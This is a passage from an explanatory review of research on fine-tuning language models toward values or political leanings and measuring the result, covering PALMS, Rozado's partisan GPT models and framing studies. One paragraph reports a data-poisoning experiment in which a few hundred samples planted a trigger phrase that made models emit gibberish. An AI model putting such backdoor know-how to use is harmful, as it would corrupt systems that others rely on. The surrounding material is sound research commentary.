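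For the third measure, the researchers had each model complete openings such as "She was very" or "People would describe the Black person as", collected 800 outputs per opening, and recorded the most common descriptive word for each group. These are the words for some of the groups at 175 billion parameters:

| Group | Starting model | Control model | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Mom | Lady | Lady |
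| Man | Hero | Gentleman | Computer |
| Christian | Rock | Salt | Salt |
| Muslim | Brotherhood | Fastest-growing | Heterosexual |
| Jewish | Ashkenazi | Gentiles | Ashkenazi |
| Atheist | Theists | Minds | Distrusted |
| Black | Combed | Sunglasses | Political |
| White | Supremacist | Albino | Canadians |

Solaiman and Dennison conclude that the target models' words were broadly more neutral, and some examples support this. The top word for Black people was "monster" in one of the smaller starting models and "thug" in another, and neither is among the target models' top words. But the control model in the table also no longer had "supremacist", which suggests that almost any fine-tuning might have removed it. Some changes were for the worse. The top word for Muslims was "Isil" in one small target model and "terrorism" in another, whereas no starting model's top word for Muslims referred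 to terrorism.

The larger problem is that we can learn very little about 800 outputs from the top word alone. That word could appear in half of them or only a handful, and "computer" may have been only slightly more common than "gentleman". Comparing how often each model used derogatory words for each group would have been more informative.

### Model size and capability

Human ratings improved more in the larger models. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, told VentureBeat that the method seemed to start working properly only above about 6 billion parameters. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the fine-tuned model extrapolates from text in GPT-3's original training data that already expresses the desired outlook. On this account, the model learns very little that is new from the 80 examples, but it becomes more likely to write like the careful, impartial sources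 in its original training data, which a larger model has presumably learned to imitate better.

This would explain why so few examples had such a broad effect, but the experiment didn't test it directly. For toxicity there is also a simpler explanation, since the largest starting model was the most toxic and so had the most room to improve.

Solaiman and Dennison suggest a scaling law in which the number of examples needed to produce a given change falls linearly as models grow exponentially. Their evidence is weak, because they fine-tuned every size of model on the same 80 examples. To support the law, they would have had to vary the number of examples at each size and find how many were needed for the same change.

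A model might also match the positions better because fine-tuning had made it blander or less able. To check, the researchers gave the largest starting and target models 18 standard tests, 13 of them arithmetic and the rest on language and general knowledge. The target model did slightly worse on eleven, better on six and the same on one. The biggest drop was in six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6%, so the fine-tuning did little damage to these abilities. The tests don't cover tasks where the new values might hurt performance, such as writing a convincing speech for a villain.

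The researchers also did not compare PALMS with a few-shot baseline. They raised the question, but the 80 examples, which total 120 kilobytes, would not fit into GPT-3's prompt. They would fit into a current model's prompt, so researchers could now run that comparison.

### Who chooses the values

The ratings measure how well answers conform to positions that Solaiman and Dennison chose. One test question was "Should two men be allowed to marry?" Under a position that opposes discrimination, a rater should give a high score to an answer in favour. If the position had defended traditional marriage, the same rater should have given that answer a low score. A model could score 5 under either position, so a 5 does not show that the model is neutral.

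Even the political position, which asks the model to be nonpartisan, makes an exception for views that undermine human rights or law. People disagree, often along party lines, about which views those are.

Solaiman and Dennison based the positions on American law and international human rights law, which they describe as the perspective they felt able to model. They think that no single body should decide how models should behave everywhere, and that members of the affected communities should help set the positions. They also recognise that a position written for a large group can marginalise minorities within it, and that writing a separate dataset for every culture would be very hard. They don't think declining to choose avoids the problem, because they regard the lack of a position as a position too.

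Some of Solaiman and Dennison's choices would be contentious both inside and outside the United States. They group traditional herbal medicine with opposition to vaccines under non-conventional medicine. The target model's advice on when to propose marriage discussed both partners' feelings, and they noted that treating marriage as a matter of love could impose a Western belief.

The choice of values is also spread over several people. OpenAI left customers to choose the values for their own applications, within the limits of its charter. The writer then turned the positions into prose, and the raters, 74% of whom were white and none over 54, decided what counted as a match. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3, welcomes the human involvement in PALMS but argues that the values and experiences of engineers, writers and evaluators all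 need scrutiny. It adds that the process takes a lot of labour, which limits who can use it.

If PALMS works by drawing on text the model has seen, it should work best for outlooks that are common in that text. Solaiman and Dennison write that GPT-3's training data is broad enough, in theory, to support nearly any position, but they also warn that the method may struggle with underrepresented cultures. They tested only one set of positions, in American English. They suggest training a comparison model on the opposite values, which would show whether the method works as well for positions that most published text opposes.

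### Are 80 examples enough?

Later experiments support the general finding that a small dataset can have a wide effect, including on topics it never mentions. They are less clear about how many examples a value needs and whether larger models need fewer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred samples taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same number worked equally well for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which suggests that the number of examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. But the experiment tested only one narrow habit, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* acknowledges that a general disposition such as compassion for animals may take more data.

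Researchers now often use far more examples, partly because language models can write them cheaply. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses 5,000 generated examples for each of 66 values, such as "non-condescending engagement". But 5,000 is a fixed setting in the procedure, so it isn't evidence that 80 would have failed.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) presents a stronger challenge. It finds that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their original training data when they are trained further, and that this tendency increases with model size. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the original data being far more plentiful than the fine-tuning data, which gives them a much stronger influence on the model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and proposes a category of "pre-train locked"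 values that only continued pretraining on selected text can change, although this is part of a proposed procedure and not an experimental result.

These claims are compatible with PALMS. Solaiman and Dennison tested their models after fine-tuning, but did not report training them further on unrelated material to see whether the new behaviour lasted. A great deal of published text also already supports the positions they chose. Eighty examples may be enough to bring out an outlook that is common in the model's training data, but far too few to establish an unfamiliar one or make it last.

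## LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and the trouble with political questionnaires

Solaiman and Dennison needed human raters to compare GPT-3's answers with positions they had written themselves. A political orientation test seems more objective and less work, because the model answers a ready-made questionnaire and a formula turns its answers into a position on a left–right scale. David Rozado, a data scientist at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, used these tests to show that he could fine-tune a chat model to the left, to the right or towards the centre. But the scores also move when an experimenter rewords the question or trains the model on mathematics, so it is hard to know what a shift on a questionnaire means.

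### Rozado's three models

Rozado built the first RightWingGPT in early 2023 from Davinci, a model in the GPT-3 family. He intended it as a counterpart to ChatGPT, whose answers he had found left-leaning. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his list of the views he wanted the model to favour, including the traditional family, Christian morality, low taxes and less regulation. The computing cost only $300, according to a Manhattan Institute brief.

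According to a passage by Rozado quoted in *The Crazy Years*, the training data included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to political questions and comments. A model trained on answers to a test will get the intended score on that test whether or not its answers to other questions have changed.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) made a later set of models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, training each one on two passes through its own collection of text.

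| Model | Published sources included | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and *Developmental Politics* by its co-founder Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

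Rozado also had GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers to political questions from each standpoint and added these to the training text. He does not report how much of each collection was synthetic, or whether any of the synthetic questions came from the tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether the magazine articles or the synthetic answers had more effect on the models' political views.

DepolarizingGPT was meant to integrate the values of several political camps. In The Fulcrum, Rozado and McIntosh call these the progressive, modernist and traditional worldviews. The public chatbot combines DepolarizingGPT with LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, and gives three answers to each prompt.

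Rozado gave the models 11 tests, including the Political Compass Test. On the four that place respondents on a two-dimensional map, RightWingGPT landed in right-leaning regions and LeftWingGPT in left-leaning ones, while DepolarizingGPT was on average closer to the centre. He reports similar results on the other seven. He shows the positions only in charts, without coordinates. For comparison, 24 chat models from various developers averaged −3.7 on the Political Compass Test's economic axis, where negative numbers mean left, and −4.2 on its social axis, where they mean libertarian.

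### How answers become coordinates

A typical statement on the Political Compass Test is "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives the two coordinates, but the weights are not public.

The weights of another quiz, 8values, are public. Both Rozado and some of his critics used a copy hosted by the quiz site IDRlabs. The quiz has four axes, including an economic axis that runs from equality to markets. For example, the statement "Oppression by corporations is more of a concern than oppression by governments," in *8values plot questions*, has a weight of 10 towards equality on the economic axis and zero on the other three.

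Suppose that strong agreement counts as 1, agreement as 0.5, disagreement as −0.5 and strong disagreement as −1 (illustrative values). A model that agrees with the statement gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 points towards equality. The quiz adds up the points from all the economic statements and, as the 8values home page explains, compares the total with the maximum possible. If *a* is the value of each answer, *w* the weight of each statement and *M* the maximum total, one way to turn the result into a percentage is

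$$\text{equality}=100\times\frac{M+\sum_i a_i w_i}{2M}.$$

With a maximum of 100 and a total of 30, the model scores 65% for equality and 35% for markets. If it had disagreed with the statement about corporations instead of agreeing, its total would have been 20 and its equality score 60%.

The calculation uses only stance. One model might agree because corporations pollute rivers, and another because voters can at least remove a government. Both would get the same 5 points, despite their different frames. A model could also adopt a new narrative frame without changing any of its questionnaire answers.

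A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret. Rozado notes that it can come from moderate views on most subjects or from strong views on both sides that cancel out. It can also come from answering at random. He also tested five base models, whose scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random choices. Their answers were often incoherent, and his automated classifier agreed with his own reading of them only 56% of the time. DepolarizingGPT's central score therefore isn't enough to show that its answers are moderate, and checking that requires a person to read them.

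### Forced answers and reworded questions

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of those studies had used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four options. To see what would happen without that pressure, Röttger and colleagues gave ten chat models the statements and the options but did not insist on a choice.

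Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer, and a version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an option for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals to answer at all.

When the prompt ended with a warning that the user would lose their job, the Mistral model always chose an option and one GPT-3.5 version nearly always did, but the GPT-4 models still almost never did. The Llama 2 models, which had responded to plain instructions, stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, it is hard to justify treating that side as the model's own politics.

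They then kept the pressure constant and made small changes to the opening question, such as replacing "opinion" with "view". These are the wordings that produced the most distant results for two models:

| Model | What the prompt asked for | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
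| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | To "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

For each model, the two points are about 3 units apart, further than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own 2020 chart. This gap is also larger than most of the shifts that Feng and colleagues got from partisan training, though they used different models. All four points are in the left-libertarian quarter of the map, so the wording affected how far the models leaned but not the overall direction. But GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 individual statements depending on the wording, and Mistral to 14.

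In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice options with writing tasks, such as a blog post giving the model's opinion of the statement. The prompt still told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the responses and matched human coders' labels on at least 99% of a sample. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed when writing freely, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement.

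These changes moved both models towards the right on economics and towards the libertarian end of the social axis. The shift could reflect a difference in ideology between the formats, or it could be a side effect of the models agreeing less often. Many of the test's social statements are authoritarian, including ones in favour of one-party states and obedience to superiors, so a model that disagrees with everything will look libertarian on them. Fine-tuning can also change how often a model agrees with statements, and on a test with unbalanced statements this would look like a change in its political views.

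Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that resemble real use, checking whether small changes to the prompt alter the result, and limiting claims to the setting tested. The next section covers measures of free text, which follow the first recommendation.

### Neutral text also moves the scores

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether fine-tuning on political text moves a model's score on the test more than fine-tuning on neutral text. They used four small chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families. For each of four tasks, they trained one copy of each model on a political dataset and another on a neutral one. The neutral datasets were film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers, and the political ones were news articles, conversations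 with voters about politics, political question-and-answer sessions and summaries of political news.

They gave the Political Compass Test to each version with ten wordings of the prompt and eight combinations of text-generation settings, which produced 2,693 usable results. Most settings, such as temperature, made little difference. Prompt wording and fine-tuning had significant effects on most scores, and for some models the effect of fine-tuning depended on the wording.

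Neutral training changed the scores about as often as political training. The figures that Kamal and colleagues give for each model add up to significant differences from the starting model's score in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and 24 of 32 after political training. They conclude that the political content of the training data doesn't lead to different shifts.

That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on how often the scores moved and not on how far. These are the sizes of some of the shifts in economic score, ignoring direction:

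| Model and task | After neutral training | After political training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, classification | 0.43 (film reviews) | 3.29 (news articles) |
| Gemma, question answering | 0.91 (mathematics) | 2.37 (political sessions) |
| Mistral, summarisation | 4.28 (scientific papers) | 2.36 (political news) |
| Llama 3, question answering | 3.20 (mathematics) | 0.40 (political sessions) |

The dataset clearly mattered, but political text didn't reliably produce the larger shift. On the social axis, the two trained versions differed significantly in 13 of the 15 comparisons the paper reports. The 8values results also weaken the claim a little, since political training moved those scores in 52 of 64 comparisons and neutral training in 45.

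The political datasets also weren't designed to push a model in one direction. The news articles, for example, came from left, right and centre, so the study tests whether training on *politics* has a distinctive effect. It can't show that partisan text works no better than mathematics. Kamal and colleagues used a single training run for almost every dataset, so some of the differences may be chance variation between runs. They trained three copies of each model on the scientific summaries, but compared only the quality of the copies' summaries, not their political scores.

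Even so, the results are a serious problem for any study without a control model. Training on mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points. If a team trained Llama 3 on right-wing essays and its economic score moved 3 points to the right, the team could not conclude from that shift alone that the model had absorbed the essays' economics. The training may instead have changed how readily the model agrees with statements, or how it interprets the instructions.

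Rozado reports no control trained on neutral text. As with the Middlebury researchers' GPT-2 models, though, his left and right models are partial controls for each other. If fine-tuning on any text shifts the score by *g*, and the slant of the text adds *l* for the left model and *r* for the right one, the distance between them is

$$(g+r)-(g+l)=r-l.$$

The common shift cancels out if it is the same for both models, which is plausible because the two text collections are similar in size and type. So the gap between LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT is good evidence that slanted text can move test scores, but it doesn't show how far either model ended up from where neutral training would have left it.

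DepolarizingGPT has no opposite model to compare it with. Chat models usually start to the left of centre on these tests, so any training that made their answers less consistent would move the score closer to the middle. DepolarizingGPT's training snippets were also, on average, more than five times as long as those of the other two models. A control model trained on long, non-political essays would show whether McIntosh's ideas contributed to the result.

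### Averaging over wordings and tests

Rozado disputes the comparison with a spinning arrow. In his main study of 24 chat models, he gave each model every test ten times, and placed each question between an introduction and an ending drawn at random from sets of 18 and 28 neutral phrases. Scores typically varied little between attempts. The median standard deviation across all models and tests was 8% of the average score, or about 0.3 points for a score of −3.7.

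This is compatible with the 3-point differences that Röttger and colleagues found, because the two procedures measure different things. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for all 62 statements, so any effect of that wording built up over the whole test. Rozado mixed the wordings within each test, so their effects would have tended to cancel out. His method gives a more stable average but doesn't show how much the wording matters. A before-and-after comparison should therefore report the shift for each wording as well as the average.

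Averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share. Rozado's prompts normally asked for one of the allowed answers, and he retried invalid responses up to ten times. He reports that dropping the request had little effect on the chat models' scores, although the share of invalid responses rose from 11% to 20%. He accepts that the criticism of forced choice is more valid than the criticism about variability. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), he concedes that forcing a choice doesn't reflect how people typically use these systems, and proposes combining several measures.

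Using several tests protects against the peculiarities of any one. Most of Rozado's 11 tests put the chat models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of the models as centrists, so he would have reached a different conclusion had he used only that test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the agreement between his tests to justify using the Political Compass Test alone, but limits its claims to positions on that test.

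Similar results across tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the tests measure agreement with short political statements. A model that becomes more inclined to agree may shift on all of them at once. Kamal and colleagues found that both wording and fine-tuning affected scores on 8values as well as the Political Compass Test, so a second questionnaire cannot replace a control model. This also applies to the five-position models discussed later, whose creators used some of these questionnaires.

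### Separating refusal from bias

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a model's willingness to answer separately from the direction of its answers. They wrote 105 statements about American social and economic issues and let the models respond in their own words. Another language model, Mistral Small, then classified each response as one of four degrees of agreement or as "prefer not to answer".

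To calibrate the scale, the researchers needed models whose politics they knew. They fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. Each version was trained on at most a few dozen question-and-answer pairs, and the liberal Llama on only 16, all based on a 12-item psychological scale of American conservatism. Including the two original models, the researchers had six models and collected 105 responses to each statement from each one.

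Their analysis uses item response theory, which test designers developed for exams and psychological questionnaires. An ordinary score gives each question a weight that somebody chose in advance. Item response theory estimates the weights from the pattern of answers. For refusals, the standard form of the model they use is

$$P(\text{refuse statement } i)=\frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}.$$

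(Their paper has a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint, since it would allow probabilities below zero or above one.) Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, and β is the value of θ at which a model would refuse this statement half the time. The discrimination α measures how well the statement separates models that tend to refuse from those that don't. Take two models with θ = 1 and θ = −1, and a statement with β = 0. If α = 2, they refuse it 88% and 12% of the time, so a refusal is informative. If α = 0.2, they refuse it 55% and 45% of the time, so you learn almost nothing about θ from a refusal.

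The program first estimates α and β for every statement. It then finds the θ that makes a language model's responses most likely. A second stage leaves out the refusals and estimates a separate θ for left–right position. It applies a similar curve to each step between degrees of agreement, so the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" can differ between statements. The two statements that best separated left from right were about universal state-funded healthcare and whether the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good.

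The refusal rates show how much a forced questionnaire can hide:

| Model family | Starting model | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

In both families, fine-tuning made the models much more willing to take sides. A test that forced the starting GPT-3.5 to choose would have missed this change and recorded only a move to the left or right. On the left–right scale, the starting models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chat models are less biased than earlier studies suggest. But the left–right estimate for the starting GPT-3.5 is based on the 7% of its responses that took a side, and those may not be typical of what it would write about politics.

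The method has other weaknesses, some of which Wachter and colleagues acknowledge in calling the work a pilot study. The scale is relative to the models they trained, so different training sets could produce a different scale. The test statements draw on the same psychological scale as the training examples, so success on them is weak evidence that the ideology spread to new subjects. A single left–right score combines social and economic views, so a libertarian is hard to tell from a centrist. The 630 responses to each statement come from only six models, so they are far from independent. Wachter and colleagues also report no human check of Mistral Small's classifications, though they criticise other studies for using unvalidated LLM judges.

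They compared the ideological versions only with the original models, and did not train a control on short, direct answers to non-political questions. Earlier research they cite found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training. A control might therefore have stopped refusing too, in which case the fall in refusals would have little to do with ideology.

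## Measuring the frame in freely written text

Questionnaire scores capture a model's stance but not its frame, so researchers who want to measure framing have models write text, such as a news summary, a story ending, or an answer to a policy question. They then need a way to score the framing in that text.

*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang et al., 2024) separates content (what a text states) from style (how it states it). In the Harwick news items, leaving out the unbuilt homes would change the content, and replacing "protect tenants" with "restrict landlords" would change the style. A frame can be conveyed through either, so a measure that covers only one will miss part of it.

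### Coding frames by hand

The oldest method is to have people label texts using a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples. The *Media Frames Corpus* (Card and colleagues, 2015) is a well-known example. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes it as containing articles on three policy issues, labelled with 15 generic frames, including "other". The frames are the same for every issue, so researchers can compare press coverage across issues. In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers would compare how often each frame appears in each model's output.

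Generic frames are suited to questions such as whether training on business news makes a model discuss immigration in economic terms. They are less useful for detecting a change in who gets the blame, because an article that blames landlords for high rents and one that blames planners could both count as economic.

The alternative is to develop frames for one issue from the texts themselves. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, using 3,314 articles from American coverage of the mpox epidemic between May and October 2022. They treated each frame as a combination of Entman's four functions, which captures much more detail, but the resulting codebook is of little use for articles on other issues, such as housing.

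Hand coding is slow and expensive, so Kunjar and colleagues also tested whether language models could do it. Generative models like GPT and Claude consistently did worse than the human coders, and sometimes worse than smaller language models. The researchers always needed some human validation to decide which model to use. They built a new dataset partly because well-known benchmarks may already be in the models' training data, which would make the models look like better coders than they are.

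Human coders aren't a perfect standard either. Kunjar and colleagues warn of "coder frames", where coders hold on to their first impressions and then find them in the text. They suggest that coders discuss disagreements and reread the text, which takes still more time.

### Giving every model the same text to rewrite

Differences in framing are easier to see when every model rewrites the same articles, because the subject and the available facts stay the same. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,000 news articles, split evenly between left, centre and right as labelled by AllSides, which rates the slant of American news. Each model summarised every article in about 100 tokens under four instructions: be faithful to the original, be centrist, lean left, or lean right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary left, centre or right.

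The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label matched the instruction or, for the faithful summaries, the original article's label.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |

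The other four models were smaller and had openly available weights. When they were told to lean right, Gemini labelled no more than 17% of any model's summaries as right-leaning. Across all nine models, Gemini labelled most of the summaries that missed the requested leaning as centre and few as the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse and suggest that safety training may make models prefer cautious language.

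Some of the collapse may come from the judge. Earlier in the study, the nine models labelled 12,000 full articles, and all of the commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, chose "centre" too often. Kennedy and colleagues report agreement with AllSides as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of articles on which the two sets of labels agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. With three equally common labels, *p*ₑ is one third. Gemini's kappa of 0.205 therefore means that it agreed with AllSides on about 47% of the articles, compared with 33% for guessing.

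This largely explains the low scores for faithful summaries. Even if a summary kept the article's slant perfectly, we would expect Gemini to match the AllSides label only about 47% of the time. The 41–44% in the table is close to that, so it is weak evidence that the models lost the original slant.

The differences between models in the other columns are probably real. Gemini labelled 95% of Grok's left-leaning summaries as left, so it can recognise a strong slant. Every model in the table did worse on the right than on the left, which may be because the models are worse at writing from the right or because Gemini is worse at recognising it. Human labels for a few hundred summaries would help to separate these explanations, but Kennedy and colleagues collected none.

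Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from a collection of political statements on 31 topics. They found instead that the models leaned left overall and rarely wrote neutral articles, even when the set of opinions was balanced. Writing an article around a set of opinions is a different task from summarising a real one, so this finding and the earlier one could both be correct, and anyone claiming that a model "collapses to the centre" should specify the task.

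### Changing a story's frame without changing the story

A rewriting task can also show how much of a text must change to shift its frame. In *From We to Me*, Patil, Bavikadi and colleagues (2026) shifted 118 stories between an individualist frame, which emphasises personal goals and achievement, and a collectivist one, which emphasises the group. They used prompting rather than fine-tuning, but their measurements would apply equally well to a fine-tuned model.

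They began with a survey of 40 questions about a story, 20 for each frame, on such things as whose goals come first and who receives recognition. A language model answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5. Their program learned from example stories which features were typical of the target frame, then picked the passages of a new story where strengthening those features would help most. A language model rewrote those passages. The system did this three times and kept the version with the best survey score. In the median story, 32% of the tokens needed rewriting.

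When GPT-4o shifted collectivist stories towards individualism this way, the survey score rose by 97% on average. A simple instruction to make the story more individualistic raised the score by 27%. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception when shifting stories towards collectivism. The simple instruction raised its collectivism score by 88%, compared with 74% for the more elaborate method.

Part of the gain comes from the design, because the system chooses the version with the highest survey score and Patil and colleagues then report that same score. Scoring by an independent judge or human readers would have been a fairer test.

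For similarity to the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\parallel Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the shares of word *x* in the new and the original story. The result is zero if the two stories use every word equally often. With GPT-4o, the divergence for individualist rewrites was 40% lower than with the simple instruction, which Patil and colleagues take to mean that the method preserved more of the story.

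But this formula compares word frequencies, not events. It also barely penalises deletions, because a word that has disappeared has a *P*(*x*) close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum. In one of Patil and colleagues' examples, the original story ends with a little girl who sells matches freezing to death on New Year's Eve. In the collectivist version, the community gathers round to keep her warm, and the death is removed. They present this as a success, although their own definition of a narrative shift requires the events to stay the same. The version produced with the simple instruction kept the death, and they count it as a failure. Checking the story's main events one by one would have shown that the death was missing.

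### Continuing the same stories at different stages of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, come closest to a before-and-after comparison, though nobody trained their models to adopt a frame. They tested four successive versions of OLMo 32B: the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued the same human-written stories from the same points, 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the way through, and the researchers compared these continuations with the original endings. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site.

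They measured the continuations with embeddings and a classifier rather than having a language model judge them. For themes, they used embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. They calculated the distance between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. The result is high when a story stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another, and low when the subject shifts by about the same amount with each sentence. For emotions, they used a classifier that assigns each sentence one label. For style, they used a second kind of embedding designed to ignore content.

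These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human ending | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

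Li and colleagues call this narrative flattening. The final model also varied its endings less by source, ending a *New Yorker* story and a self-published one in nearly the same style.

They also write that the final model was further from human writing than the base model on the emotional measures, but in the opposite direction. Their figures don't show this greater distance. Compared with human writing, conflict was 27 percentage points more common in the base model's text and 12.5 points less common in the final model's. The final model was also closer to the human figure for surprise, and the two models were about equally far off for neutral sentences.

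The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction in chat format. Any change between the base model and the first fine-tuned version therefore combines the effects of training and the prompt. The later versions all had the same prompt, and variation in style continued to fall across them, from 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning to about 0.5 by the end.

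Flattening can look like a change of frame, because a story with less conflict is less likely to need a villain. If a team turned a base model into a patriotic chat model and it began to write gentler stories about the nation, ordinary chat training alone could explain the change.

### How the prompt's wording affects the answer

A prompt alone can put a frame into the answer. Patel and Pavlick showed this with older models in 2021, in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?* They used 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia. Each pair has a sentence that editors considered biased and their more neutral revision, which differs by only a few words. In one pair, George W. Bush either "said" that the Patriot Act had led to charges against more than 400 suspects or "claimed" it, which casts doubt on the statement.

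Four sizes of GPT-2, and later GPT-3, continued both versions of each sentence three times. To test whether the two sets of continuations differed, Patel and Pavlick trained a new language model on each set and measured its perplexity on both kinds of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. If the wording of the original sentences had made no difference, each model's two scores would have been about equal. For the smallest GPT-2, the model trained on continuations of biased sentences scored 30.2 on that kind of text and 35.1 on continuations of neutral sentences. The model trained on continuations of neutral sentences scored 31.5 on that kind of text and 37.4 on the other.

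Word lists showed where some of the difference lay. Positive words made up 5.0% of the continuations after biased sentences and 4.0% after neutral ones. For negative words, the figures were 4.9% and 3.8%. A topic model found no significant difference in broad subject. With GPT-3, a sentiment classifier rated 46% of sentences negative after biased prompts and 30% after neutral ones. (The paper's text gives the shares of neutral sentences the wrong way round. Each set adds up to 100% only if 31% were neutral after biased prompts and 54% after neutral prompts.)

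These measures show that loaded wording made the text more emotional, but they don't show which side the text took. Patel and Pavlick pooled sentences biased in all directions, so any political shifts could have cancelled out.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested which side of an issue models' answers support. Their experiment, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, including immigration, abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza. They tested seven open-weight models and three closed ones, and registered their predictions before collecting data. A five-point scale measures how far each answer supports the side they had designated "pro".

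The baseline questions come from national election surveys, which try to avoid partisan language. The researchers then introduced three kinds of political signal:

- **Contested terms.** Two versions of a question differ only in words that opposing sides tend to use, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".
- **Loaded premises.** The question includes an assumption that favours one side. A question on immigration might mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth.
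- **User biographies.** The survey question stays the same, but the prompt describes the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. There were 2,700 profiles.

For the first two, the models answered both by choosing an option and by writing freely, five times per prompt. The biography tests used only multiple choice. Three language models scored the free-text answers.

All ten models moved towards the side associated with the words in the question. Averaged over models and formats, the difference between the "pro" and "anti" versions was 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 for loaded premises. These are the ranges across models:

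| Signal and answer format | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms, multiple choice | 0.51–1.55 | 0.16–1.01 |
| Contested terms, free text | 0.27–0.92 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Loaded premises, multiple choice | 0.37–1.26 | 0.34–0.92 |
| Loaded premises, free text | 1.02–2.21 | 0.70–1.79 |

Almost all of these effects remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for correlation between answers on the same topic. The exceptions were the premise effects for Command A and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in multiple choice.

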